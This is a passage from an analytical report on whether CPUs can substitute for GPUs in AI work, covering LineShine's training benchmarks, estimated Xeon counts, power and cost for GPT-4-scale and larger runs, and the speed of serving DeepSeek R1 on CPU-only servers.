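Still, 15.7 per cent utilisation is high for CPUs. Zhang and colleagues list a cosmology model that other researchers trained on 16,384 of Fugaku's processors at about 2 per cent. The GPU runs of language models in the same list range from 23 to 55 per cent. One of them, MegaScale, reached 2.17 exaflop/s on 12,288 A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, one generation before the H100. LineShine is therefore slower at training than a large cluster of these older GPUs.

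### The same model on CPUs and on GPUs

A second group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), ran the same kind of model on LineShine and on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has GPU-type accelerators. This allows a much closer comparison. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes how they trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Chemists can use such a network in place of quantum calculations that take far longer.

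| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 40,960 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| Peak at 32 bits, exaflop/s | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Peak at 16 bits, exaflop/s | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Training speed, exaflop/s | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of 32-bit peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Training speed including start-up, exaflop/s | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Speed-up from new software | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |

LineShine was about 15 per cent faster than CNIS and used fewer processors. However, the model had to use 32-bit numbers because its force predictions need to be very accurate. In that format, LineShine has 1.7 times the peak speed of CNIS, but lower utilisation removed most of this advantage.

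Language models can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision CNIS has more than twice LineShine's peak speed. If CNIS kept its 35.5 per cent utilisation, it would reach 7.5 exaflop/s, nearly five times what Zhang and colleagues achieved on LineShine. That estimate is probably too high, because with faster arithmetic the accelerators would spend more of their time waiting for data. But the ranking would very likely still be reversed, with CNIS ahead of LineShine.

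PyTorch can queue work on a GPU so that communication and calculation run at the same time, but its CPU version has no equivalent, so Zhou and colleagues also had to build one. They divided up the 38 cores of each cluster, giving 32 to calculation, five to communication and one to the operating system. Using fewer cores for calculation barely reduced performance, because 32 were already enough to use all the memory bandwidth.

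### Does LineShine train language models?

Neither of these networks is a language model. Shenzhen Government Online lists artificial intelligence, climate science and biomedicine among the fields that LineShine supports, but this general description is not evidence that anyone has trained a large language model on the machine.

The satellite-image model resembles a language model in its arithmetic. It is a transformer with 36 layers, and it represents each token as a list of 3,840 numbers, so its matrices are about the size of Falcon-7B's. LineShine could clearly do the calculations for a language model of several billion parameters. It is less certain that it could do them at 1.54 exaflop/s, mainly because of the batch size.

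Zhang and colleagues processed 252 million tokens in each step, or about 12,300 per node. The language-model runs in their list used between 4 and 20 million tokens per step. With a batch of 16.8 million, as in the H100 run on that list, each LineShine node would process only about 820 tokens before the nodes had to combine their gradients. The amount of gradient data would be the same, so communication would take up much more of the time. Developers can divide the work in other ways, but these also need communication. They can't simply use larger batches either, because beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns per step.

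The speed test was also short. Zhang and colleagues timed 20 steps and averaged the last ten. By the usual formula, each step requires 6 × 6.3 billion × 252 million operations, which take about six seconds at the reported speed, so the whole test lasted around two minutes.

Zhou and colleagues ran their largest model, with 11.5 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps. At the reported step times, this took LineShine about two and a half hours, after a 24-minute startup. The run used roughly 10²² operations, a third of the total for Fugaku-LLM, which took two months to train. They did not finish training this model, and the only one they trained fully has about a billion parameters. LineShine has therefore sustained for hours a speed that would let it train a small language model quickly, but a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take it about ten years.

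### How many H100s is LineShine worth?

The answer depends on what the chips are doing. This table assumes all 45,360 processors, except in the last row.

| Basis of comparison | One LX2 | One H100 | H100s needed to match LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 4 | 3.35 | 54,000 |
| 64-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 60.3 | 67 | 41,000 |
| 8-bit whole numbers, peak, trillion operations per second | 960 | 1,979 | 22,000 |
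| BF16 peak, trillion operations per second | 240 | 989 | 11,000 |
| Measured training speed, trillion operations per second | 38 | 232 | 6,700 |

The last row compares the satellite-image run with the training of a 60-billion-parameter language model, also from the list by Zhang and colleagues, which reached 1.42 exaflop/s on 6,144 H100s. The language model's run had a utilisation of only 23 per cent. At the 40 per cent assumed earlier for the H100, about 3,900 H100s would be enough to match the satellite-image run.

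Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s implies that 11,000 would draw about 14 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. LineShine needs 42.2 megawatts for the same peak speed in BF16, about three times as much. (The ratio would be somewhat lower if both figures covered the same equipment.)

The difference is larger in actual training. If the CPUs draw as much power as they do in Linpack, the nodes that Zhang and colleagues used would need about 38 megawatts. An equally fast H100 cluster would need 5 to 8 megawatts, depending on its utilisation. LineShine therefore uses roughly five to eight times as much electricity for the same training. That is a large disadvantage for a company, but far smaller than the thousandfold disadvantage at the top of CSET's range.

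### Do We Still Need GPUs?

In June 2026, the supercomputing researchers Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka asked in *Do We Still Need GPUs? Rethinking AI and Scientific Computing on Matrix-Enhanced CPUs* whether CPUs like the LX2 could make GPUs unnecessary. Dongarra co-founded the TOP500, Hoefler works at ETH Zurich, and Matsuoka heads the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), an extended edition followed in July, with a companion part led by Matsuoka that draws on evidence from Fugaku and the LX2.

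The subtitle limits the question to CPUs with matrix units. LineShine gets most of its speed from those units, which a developer using ordinary servers with older CPUs would not have.

LineShine's results are good evidence that scientific simulation doesn't require GPUs. It leads in both 64-bit tests, and its energy use is within the range of the GPU machines. A laboratory that combines simulation with neural networks can also run both on the same processors. Zhou and colleagues argue that the two kinds of work are becoming equally important, and that large supercomputers are ideal for both because they handle long and short number formats.

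The case is much weaker for AI training. Tom's Hardware calls LineShine "a genuine double-precision champion" but says it is not a world-leading machine for AI training, citing its fourth place in HPL-MxP. It also reports that LineShine uses about 42 per cent more power than El Capitan. Matching one H100 in BF16 takes about four LX2s at peak, and six in the training runs above, so a CPU cluster needs many more nodes, with more network equipment and more parts that can fail during a long run.

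These objections matter less to a buyer who cannot get H100s. The accelerators in CNIS peak at 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about twice as many as an LX2. A government choosing between chips of that class and the slower CPU might accept the CPU to get better simulation performance, more memory per processor or a supply it controls. The experts quoted by Reuters (2026) thought that LineShine's first place might reveal more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in the AI race.

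China hardly relies on LineShine for AI. Global Times cites an official figure of 2,592 exaflop/s for the country's "intelligent computing capacity" in September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as seems likely, LineShine's peak is about 0.4 per cent of it.

It is less clear whether the LX2 still counts as general-purpose hardware. Morgan thinks of it, along with Intel's recent server CPUs, as "a kind of hybrid CPU-GPU complex with the graphics capabilities stripped out". But the LX2's cores can run an operating system and ordinary programs without another processor, which a GPU can't do.

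### Who made the chips?

Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, was the system's chief designer, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Less is known about the processor. The official TOP500 announcement describes it only as a custom Chinese design, without naming a company.

Morgan attributes the LX2 to the Shenzhen centre and Huawei, presumably Huawei's chip division HiSilicon. The software that Zhou and colleagues used on LineShine is weak, indirect evidence for this. It included a maths library called KML, and Huawei supplies a library of the same name for its Kunpeng server CPUs. But Huawei's library might also run on an Arm chip from another designer.

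The LX2's manufacturer is also inferred. Morgan assumes that China had to rely on SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, for earlier supercomputers, and he sees LineShine as continuing that approach. He also suspects that each LX2 has more than 304 cores, so that the manufacturer can switch off defective ones and still use the chip. If he is right, production may be difficult, but we can't infer from this how many usable chips are produced.

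Building LineShine took at least 45,360 working LX2s, each with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or about 363,000 stacks in all. The source of that memory matters for compute governance. Epoch AI lists high-bandwidth memory among the main bottlenecks for AI chips, and a developer who switches from GPUs to processors like the LX2 still needs it. The number of LX2s outside LineShine is unknown, as is the cost of the chips and of the whole machine.

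Outsiders know as much as they do about LineShine partly because the centre chose to publish. Tom's Hardware reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist. Morgan describes two Chinese exascale systems from that period that experts heard about only through leaks. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, from August 2025, includes results from a 256-node pilot system with LX2 chips, the processor used in LineShine. The centre unveiled the full machine eight months later, in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026). Readers of the flame study could have learned that the chip existed, but not that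 the centre would install 45,360 of them.

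## What a frontier training run would take on server CPUs

Intel sells its Xeon server processors to any business that can pay, so they are a better test of what ordinary hardware can do than LineShine's custom chips. On paper, about 44,000 top-end 128-core Xeons could train a model of GPT-4's size in 100 days. With Xeons from the last generation before Intel added a matrix unit, the same run would take about two million processors.

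### Two training runs

The smaller of two example runs takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate for GPT-4 and slightly below the one in the Fugaku project's slides. The larger takes 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Suppose that each has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that the CPUs achieve 20 per cent of their peak speed. Then:

number of chips = operations ÷ (seconds × utilisation × peak operations per second)

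The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base speed of 2.0 billion cycles per second, according to Supermicro's *CPU Information*. Intel (2022) gave a figure of 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle for a core with the first version of its matrix unit. If the 6980P's cores match that, the chip's peak is 128 × 1,024 × 2.0 billion, or about 262 trillion operations per second.

The Xeon Platinum 8380 belongs to the generation just before Intel added the matrix unit. It has 40 cores running at 2.3 billion cycles per second, and each performs 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, for a total of 5.9 trillion per second. The table also includes the H100, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier.

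| | Xeon 6980P (matrix unit) | Xeon 8380 (no matrix unit) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 262 | 5.9 | 989 |
| Assumed utilisation | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Smaller run: chips | 44,000 | 2.0 million | 5,900 |
| Smaller run: power, megawatts | 22 | 530 | 7 |
| Smaller run: price of the chips | $790 million | not estimated | $180 million |
| Smaller run: share of 2026 server-CPU output | 0.13% | 5.8% | – |
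| Larger run: chips | 1.1 million | 49 million | 146,000 |
| Larger run: power, megawatts | 550 | 13,300 | 180 |
| Larger run: price of the chips | $19.6 billion | not estimated | $4.4 billion |
| Larger run: share of 2026 server-CPU output | 3.2% | 144% | – |

The CPU prices are based on the $17,800 that Intel charged for the 6980P at its launch in 2024, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's latest flagship 128-core Xeon CPU costs $17,800*. The H100 price is an assumed $30,000. The CPU power figures cover only the processors, at 500 watts for the 6980P and 270 watts for the 8380. The H100 power figures follow Sastry and colleagues and include the rest of the server, so the real gap in power is somewhat wider.

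Each H100 does the work of about 7.5 of the new Xeons or 336 of the old ones. Using the new Xeons instead of H100s would cost about 4.5 times as much, which is below Khan's range of 10 to 1,000. Newer AI chips would widen the gap again. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 2,500 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs could do the smaller run and 63,000 the larger.

A government or a large company could pay for the smaller run. The processors would cost $790 million, and the servers, memory and network would add a great deal to that. Electricity would cost only about $5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, since drawing 22 megawatts for 100 days uses 53 gigawatt-hours. With the old Xeons, electricity for the smaller run would cost about $130 million, and the larger run would need the output of about 13 large nuclear reactors.

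At the training speed its users measured, LineShine would need 150 days for the smaller run and about ten years for the larger. Finishing in 100 days would take one and a half LineShines for the smaller run and 38 for the larger. A machine big enough for the smaller run is not hard to imagine, since LineShine already has almost exactly 44,000 processors.

### Intel's matrix unit

Between the two Xeons, the number of cores rises about threefold and the peak speed 45-fold. Most of the difference comes from Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), the matrix unit Intel introduced with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors.

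AMX adds two things to each core. One is a set of eight tiles, which are small two-dimensional memories of one kilobyte each. The other is a circuit called TMUL, which multiplies the contents of two tiles and adds the result to a third. In 16 cycles, Intel says, it can multiply a block of 16 by 32 numbers by one of 32 by 16. The result has 16 × 16 entries, and each takes 32 multiplications and 32 additions. The unit's speed is therefore

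16 × 16 × 32 × 2 ÷ 16 = 1,024 operations per cycle.

Intel advertises this as 16 times the speed of its vector unit, but it compares 16-bit numbers on the matrix unit with 32-bit numbers on the vector unit. As a rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of two and the matrix unit for a factor of eight. Intel's figures for 8-bit whole numbers on both units also show an eightfold gain, from 256 to 2,048 operations per cycle.

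The AMX unit that provides the eightfold gain occupies only about 12 per cent of the area of a core and its caches, according to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026). A chip maker can therefore make a CPU usable for training, though still expensive, without giving up much of its general-purpose capability.

### A common standard for Intel and AMD

So far only some server CPUs have such a unit. Intel offers AMX only in its Xeons, and its main rival, AMD, has nothing equivalent in its current server chips. This may change, because in 2026 the two companies published a joint specification called AI Compute Extensions (ACE). According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, they intend it for everything from laptops to servers. AMD apparently plans to include it in its Zen 7 cores, but Intel's timetable is unclear.

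Software support for ACE is arriving before the chips. LLVM's *[X86] Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support* (2026) records the July addition of ACE instructions to a widely used compiler, a program that translates source code into a chip's instructions.

An ACE instruction takes two blocks of 16 by 4 numbers in 8-bit format, combines every row of one with every row of the other, and adds the results to the running totals in a tile. There are 16 × 16 = 256 results, and each takes four multiplications, for a total of 1,024. TweakTown describes this as 1,024 multiplications per clock cycle, and TechSpot reports that ACE can do up to 16 times as many operations as the existing vector instructions for the same inputs.

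But the specification defines only the result of an instruction, and the chip designer decides how fast it runs. As xpu.pub points out, a designer could build enough multipliers for all 256 results at once, or only enough for one row of 16, reusing the multipliers that the vector unit already has. The second design would enlarge the CPU by about 3 per cent but take 16 cycles to do what the first does in one, so two chips that both support ACE could differ 16-fold in peak speed.

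xpu.pub expects the cheaper version and only a modest speed-up, because a program has to move results out of a tile one row at a time, so filling the tile faster would achieve little. That seems right for small matrices. In a large multiplication, however, a tile collects many results before the program empties it. With Falcon-7B's lists of 4,544 numbers, a core would execute 1,136 of these instructions for every 16 rows it moved out, so a full set of multipliers could be well worth having.

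The difference is large enough to decide whether CPUs are a practical substitute. If a future 128-core chip with ACE did 16-bit arithmetic no faster than a good vector unit, the smaller run would need about 350,000 of them. With full-speed hardware comparable to AMX, it would need 44,000. TechSpot says ACE is not aimed at replacing GPUs in large-scale training. That is probably what Intel and AMD intend, but a developer without GPUs could still use it for that purpose.

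### Is 20 per cent realistic?

The 20 per cent figure is a guess, but Intel's own tests provide a check on it. Intel trained several older kinds of neural network on a 56-core Xeon with AMX and on the 40-core 8380. At equal clock speeds the newer chip's peak is about 22 times as high, but it trained the networks only 3.5 to 10.3 times as fast. If the old chip reached 60 per cent of its peak in these tests, the new one reached between 9 and 28 per cent. The tests ran on single servers, and thousands of servers training together will reach a smaller share of their peak. At LineShine's 15.7 per cent, the smaller run would need 56,000 Xeons instead of 44,000.

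The 6980P can run all its cores at 3.2 billion cycles per second for some work, and at that speed the training run would need only 28,000 chips. But heavy matrix arithmetic uses a lot of power, so the chip may not be able to sustain that speed within its 500-watt limit.

**Memory bandwidth.** The 6980P has 12 memory channels, and ServeTheHome's *Welcome Back Intel Xeon 6900P Reasserts Intel Server Leadership* gives their top speed as 8,800 million transfers per second. At eight bytes per transfer, that is about 845 billion bytes per second, roughly a fifth of what LineShine's chip gets from its fast memory. The Xeon has to perform about 310 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, almost exactly as many as Google's seventh-generation TPU. In training, multiplying by large weight matrices easily meets that threshold. Other steps, such as normalising each layer's output, do not, and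 a CPU with slower memory spends longer on them.

The old Xeon, by contrast, does arithmetic so slowly that 29 operations per byte are enough to keep it busy, so it might well exceed 20 per cent utilisation. Even at 50 per cent, the smaller run would need nearly 800,000 of them.

**Network traffic.** Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula. Training needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 6.4 terabytes in total. Intel's test servers had two processors and one terabyte of memory each, so 16 of them could comfortably hold a copy of the model. The 44,000 Xeons would make 22,000 servers, enough for about 1,380 copies.

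With 16.8 million tokens per batch, as in the H100 run that Zhang and colleagues list, training would take about 496,000 steps of 17.4 seconds each. In each step, every server has to combine its gradients with those of the matching servers in all the other copies of the model. With the ring method used on Fugaku, each server sends about 100 gigabytes per step. That takes 80 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection, far longer than the step, but 2 seconds over a 400-gigabit connection and half a second on LineShine's network. Ordinary servers could therefore do the arithmetic for the run, but they would need a much faster network than an ordinary office has.

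Dividing the model among 16 servers also slows training. Suppose the developer uses pipeline parallelism, as on Fugaku, with one stage on each server. Each copy of the model receives about 12,200 tokens per step. If it processes them in 10 portions, the last portion comes out after 25 turns, and each server works for only 10 of them. With 40 portions, each server works for 40 of 55 turns, or 73 per cent of the time. But each portion then has only about 300 tokens, and with any fewer the matrix units would sit idle while weights load from memory. Better schedules reduce the servers' idle time but don't eliminate it.

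The arrangement does not work for the old Xeons. Two million of them would make almost a million servers, so a batch of 16.8 million tokens would give each server just 17 tokens to process between gradient exchanges.

If each server breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 22,000 has a failure about every two hours, and the larger run's 552,000 servers have one every 286 seconds. Zhai and colleagues measured a loss of 284 seconds per crash. At that rate, the smaller run would lose about 4 per cent of its time, and the larger one would make almost no progress. The developer would need software that replaces a broken server while the others keep working.

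**Software.** Getting one server to use AMX is easy. Intel says it takes "near zero effort", since the standard AI programs already include Intel's library, and PyTorch's documentation explains how to use AMX for both training and inference. But the teams on Fugaku and LineShine had to rewrite much of the communication and memory management before their machines worked well, and a cluster of Xeons would need the same work. A few good engineers could probably do this in a year or so.

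Based on these tests, the smaller run looks feasible for a developer with modern Xeons and a very good network. The larger run needs about 24 times as many processors as LineShine has, and nobody has shown that a CPU cluster that large can train a single model.

### Could anyone get the processors?

Server CPUs are a much larger market than AI chips. 聯合新聞網's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施 明年伺服器CPU出貨量將突破4,800萬顆* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES counts 28.4 million shipped in 2025. DIGITIMES's forecasts for the two main kinds of server add up to 34 million in 2026, and the shares in the table use that total. Other forecasts for 2026 are slightly higher. Another DIGITIMES figure, for 2027, implies about 36 million in 2026, and Digital Citizen's *AI Server CPU Market Could Surpass $210 Billion by 2030* gives 38 million.

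This count puts even the larger run at only about 3 per cent of a year's output, which understates the share needed because most server CPUs have far fewer than 128 cores and many have no AMX. The research firm TrendForce expects AMD to supply about 27 per cent of 2026's server CPUs and Arm designs more than 20 per cent, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：估今年Server CPU出貨年增31% 明年突破40%* (2026). That leaves Intel with at most about 53 per cent, or 18 million. If the developer had to use 32-core Xeons, the larger run would take 4.4 million of them, about a quarter of Intel's output.

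At the launch price, the 1.1 million Xeons for the larger run would cost nearly a year's revenue for Intel's data-centre and AI division. The division's revenue was $5.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026).

Server CPUs are also scarce and more expensive this year. Tech Times reports waits of up to six months for some Xeons, up from the usual one or two weeks, and price rises of as much as 20 per cent since March. In *It's not just memory anymore*, Sims cites server makers who no longer receive enough processors from Intel or AMD. AI is the main cause of the shortage. When AI agents run programs and call other software, much of that work happens on CPUs, and Intel's chief executive told investors that data centres had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four.

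A buyer would have trouble secretly getting a million top-end Xeons in such a market. An order for 44,000 would be easier to hide, especially if the buyer spread it over several companies and a couple of years.

Companies and governments already own millions of older processors. The smaller run would take two million of them, or 5.8 per cent of a year's world output, and a very large cloud company might have that many in its data centres. For anyone else, collecting them would be slow and conspicuous. Even at $1,000 apiece, they would cost $2 billion, more than twice as much as the new Xeons.

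### If training needs less computing power

Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so training a model as capable as GPT-4 takes fewer operations each year. All the numbers above leave out this decline because they are based on a fixed 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the requirement falls. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months, a nearly 3-fold fall each year. Later estimates are higher and less certain. One has a central value of a 6-fold fall each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, and another ranges from 16 to 60. The table shows what the smaller run would need after three years at each rate, still assuming 100 days and 20 per cent utilisation.

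| Reduction per year | Operations needed after three years | Xeon 6980Ps | Xeon 8380s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1,600 | 73,000 |
| 6 times | 9.3 × 10²² | 200 | 9,100 |
| 16 times | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 11 | 480 |
| 60 times | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | fewer than 1 | 9 |

If training became 3 times more efficient each year, a university could train such a model on new CPUs, and a large company could do it on old ones. Anyone with a good server could do it if the yearly gain were 60 times.

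The highest rate is hard to believe as a general trend. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If the computation needed to match it had fallen 60-fold every year since, three and a half years would have brought it down to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 2,500 times less than Fugaku-LLM used in 2024. The range from 16 to 60 describes how fast other developers catch up with an ability that a leading model already has. They can do this partly by training on the leading model's answers, which requires someone to have trained that model first, and so far that has meant using AI chips. It is also unclear whether a method that saves 90% of the computation in a huge run would save the same share in a small one.

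The same progress also helps GPU owners. If a new method cuts the required computation tenfold, a developer using H100s also needs a tenth as many chips, and a developer using CPUs still needs 7.5 Xeons to match each H100. The H100 owner would probably keep all the chips and train a better model. A developer with 1/25 of the leader's computing power would reach the same level about 2.9 years later if computing requirements fall threefold each year, or 1.8 years later if they fall sixfold.

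Some methods could suit one kind of chip better than others, as SLIDE's hashing suited CPUs. But most researchers develop and test their ideas on GPUs, so the methods that remain in use tend to be those that run well on GPUs. One example is the use of very short number formats, which CPU makers have been slow to support. According to xpu.pub, ACE is the first specification to define CPU instructions for 4-bit numbers with a fractional part.

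Whether algorithmic progress matters for compute governance depends on the goal. Regulators who want to track whoever has the most capable AI can keep monitoring the best chips, because the leaders will keep using the best ones they can get. But if the goal is to keep everyone from gaining a particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, the controls fail once the computing power needed for it falls within reach of CPUs. Rules that held back the owners of AI chips would also remove the main reason CPU developers stay behind.

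### The argument from the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to do most of what people would like AI to do. If it does this with a modest amount of computation, a modest number of CPUs could in principle do the same.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right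 software.

Four Xeon 6980Ps can reach 10^15 FLOP/s at peak, or 19 at 20 per cent utilisation. It would take 170 of the older Xeon 8380s at peak. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, any medium-sized company already owns enough processors to run something as capable as a human mind.

This argument depends mostly on the condition "given the right software". The brain shows that some arrangement of 10¹⁵ operations per second suffices, but not how to find it, and Carlsmith says that creating the software may be extremely hard. His range of estimates is also very wide. Neurons may do much computation inside their branches that a simple count of signals leaves out. He thought it unlikely that the brain needs more than 10²¹ operations per second, but matching one brain at that rate would take 19 million Xeons at 20 per cent utilisation, more than Intel sells in a year.

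Even if 10¹⁵ is correct, memory speed may be a better measure than arithmetic. A synapse stores its strength where it does its work, whereas a CPU has to fetch each number from memory. If the computer must read one byte for every signal, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second require 10 to 1,000 trillion bytes per second. Four Xeons can read 3.4 trillion bytes per second, which would be 3 to 300 times too slow, so the better estimate is a dozen to more than a thousand chips.

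The estimate also covers only running a mind, not training one, which is harder for CPUs. One way to extend it to training is to count the operations in 30 years of human life. At 10¹⁵ per second, they come to about 10²⁴, which 2,100 Xeons could perform in 100 days. GPT-4's training took an estimated 20 times as much computation, yet GPT-4 could not do many things that a 30-year-old does easily. Either today's training methods are much less efficient than the brain's, or the brain starts with a great deal that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. In the second case, a developer would first have to repeat some of evolution's search, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

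## Running open-weight models on CPU servers

Few people could pay for a frontier training run on CPUs, but many could run a model that someone else has trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V3 and R1 language models, so anyone can download them. A server without a GPU can run R1 at roughly 6 to 15 tokens per second, about as fast as people read, but it is poorly suited to running thousands of copies at once.

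### Why memory limits the speed

V3 and R1 share a mixture-of-experts design. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that they have 671 billion parameters and use only 37 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, a server has to hold 671 gigabytes in memory and read 37 gigabytes for every token it generates.

Each token also takes 74 billion operations, two for each active weight. On a single Xeon 6980P, the two speed limits are far apart:

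- arithmetic: 74 billion operations ÷ 262 trillion per second = 0.3 milliseconds
- reading the weights: 37 billion bytes ÷ 845 billion per second = 44 milliseconds

The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), which presents a small language model designed for CPUs, explains that a single user has no other requests to share the cost of loading the weights. The best possible speed is therefore

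tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Twelve channels of ordinary server memory deliver about 500 billion bytes per second. If generating each token requires reading 37 billion bytes of weights, that allows about 13 tokens per second. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would double the speed but reduce quality somewhat, and using 16 bits would halve the speed.

Mixture-of-experts models suit CPU servers, whose memory is large and cheap but slow, because they use only some of their weights for each token. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would produce less than one token per second on the same machine. In LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025), Intel's engineers reported that R1 took 68 milliseconds per token on two Xeon 6980Ps. A model with only 70 billion weights took 77 milliseconds because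 it uses all of them for every token.

All the weights do need to fit in memory. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes a machine that had to fetch a 235-billion-parameter model's experts from a solid-state drive. The drive supplied about 2.4 billion bytes per second and each token required 12 billion, so the predicted speed was 0.2 tokens per second. The machine reached 0.44, presumably because some of the weights were already in memory.

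### Measured speeds and prices

In January 2025, Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, published a parts list for running R1 on two AMD server CPUs. According to PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot*, the parts cost $6,000, including $3,400 for 768 gigabytes of memory, and the machine generated 6 to 8 tokens per second. Carrigan estimated that enough GPU memory to hold the same 8-bit model would cost over $100,000. Server CPUs have since become scarcer, so his machine probably costs more today.

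Hardware Corner's *How Fast Can You Run DeepSeek V3 LLM Model* describes a very similar build. *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* reports a test of Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. This result is from a single blog, so it is weaker evidence than the others. The table compares each measured speed with the limit from the formula.

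| | DeepSeek V3, 8-bit | DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | Kimi-K2.5, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 AMD EPYCs | 2 Xeon 6980Ps | 1 AMD EPYC 9175F |
| Peak bandwidth, billion bytes per second | 1,075 | 1,690 | 614 |
| Read per token, billion bytes | 37 | 37 | 16 |
| Limit, tokens per second | 29 | 46 | 38 |
| Measured, tokens per second | 6–7 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| Price | $6,000–14,000 | $35,600 (CPUs only, at launch) | about $15,000 |

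The machines reached between a fifth and a third of their limits. One reason is that a processor reads its own memory much faster than memory attached to another processor. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HiNa-MoE*, measured 234 billion bytes per second for local memory on a two-processor Xeon server and 95 billion for the other processor's memory. Software not designed for this difference gains little from a second processor. Intel's engineers found that one copy of llama.cpp, the program Carrigan used, ran more slowly on two Xeons than on one.

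Their own software read the experts' weights at 1.45 trillion bytes per second, 85 per cent of the peak. At that rate, reading 37 billion bytes takes about 26 milliseconds, so the other 42 milliseconds must have gone on attention, overheads and less efficient reading. They expected to save about 10 per cent by removing delays caused by the programming language Python. Better software could therefore speed up these servers, up to the limit set by the memory.

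Models run more slowly at higher precision. In *Running the Deepseek R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity*, which AMD sponsored, ServeTheHome ran R1 in 16-bit format on two of AMD's 192-core processors and got about 1.9 tokens per second after some tuning.

### Serving many users from one reading

A server can read a weight once and use it for many users' tokens, which is called batching. In a mixture of experts, small batches save little because different tokens use different experts. DeepSeek's models route each token to eight of 256 experts in each layer. If the routing is independent across B users' tokens, the chance that none of them uses a particular expert is (1 − 8/256)^B. The parameter counts imply that about 17 billion weights are used for every token and the rest belong to experts, so the server has to read the following amounts of data.

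| Users writing at once | Read per step, gigabytes | Read per token, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 16 | 277 | 17 |
| 64 | 585 | 9 |
| 256 | 671 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 671 | 0.7 |

The saving becomes large only with hundreds of users, and each step then requires reading the whole model. If every user is to get 10 tokens per second, each step can take at most a tenth of a second. In that time, the two Xeons can read 145 gigabytes at Intel's best rate, which is enough for about seven users, or 70 tokens per second in total.

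DeepSeek instead spreads the experts over many H800s, a version of the H100, so that each GPU holds only a few of them and reads them from its own fast memory. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* relays the company's figures: a server with eight GPUs wrote about 14,800 tokens per second, with an average of 20 to 22 per user. That is over 200 times the Xeon estimate, for about seven times the price if an H800 costs the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H100. Per dollar spent on processors, the GPUs wrote about 30 times as much. (DeepSeek used other GPUs to read the prompts, so its full system had a smaller advantage.)

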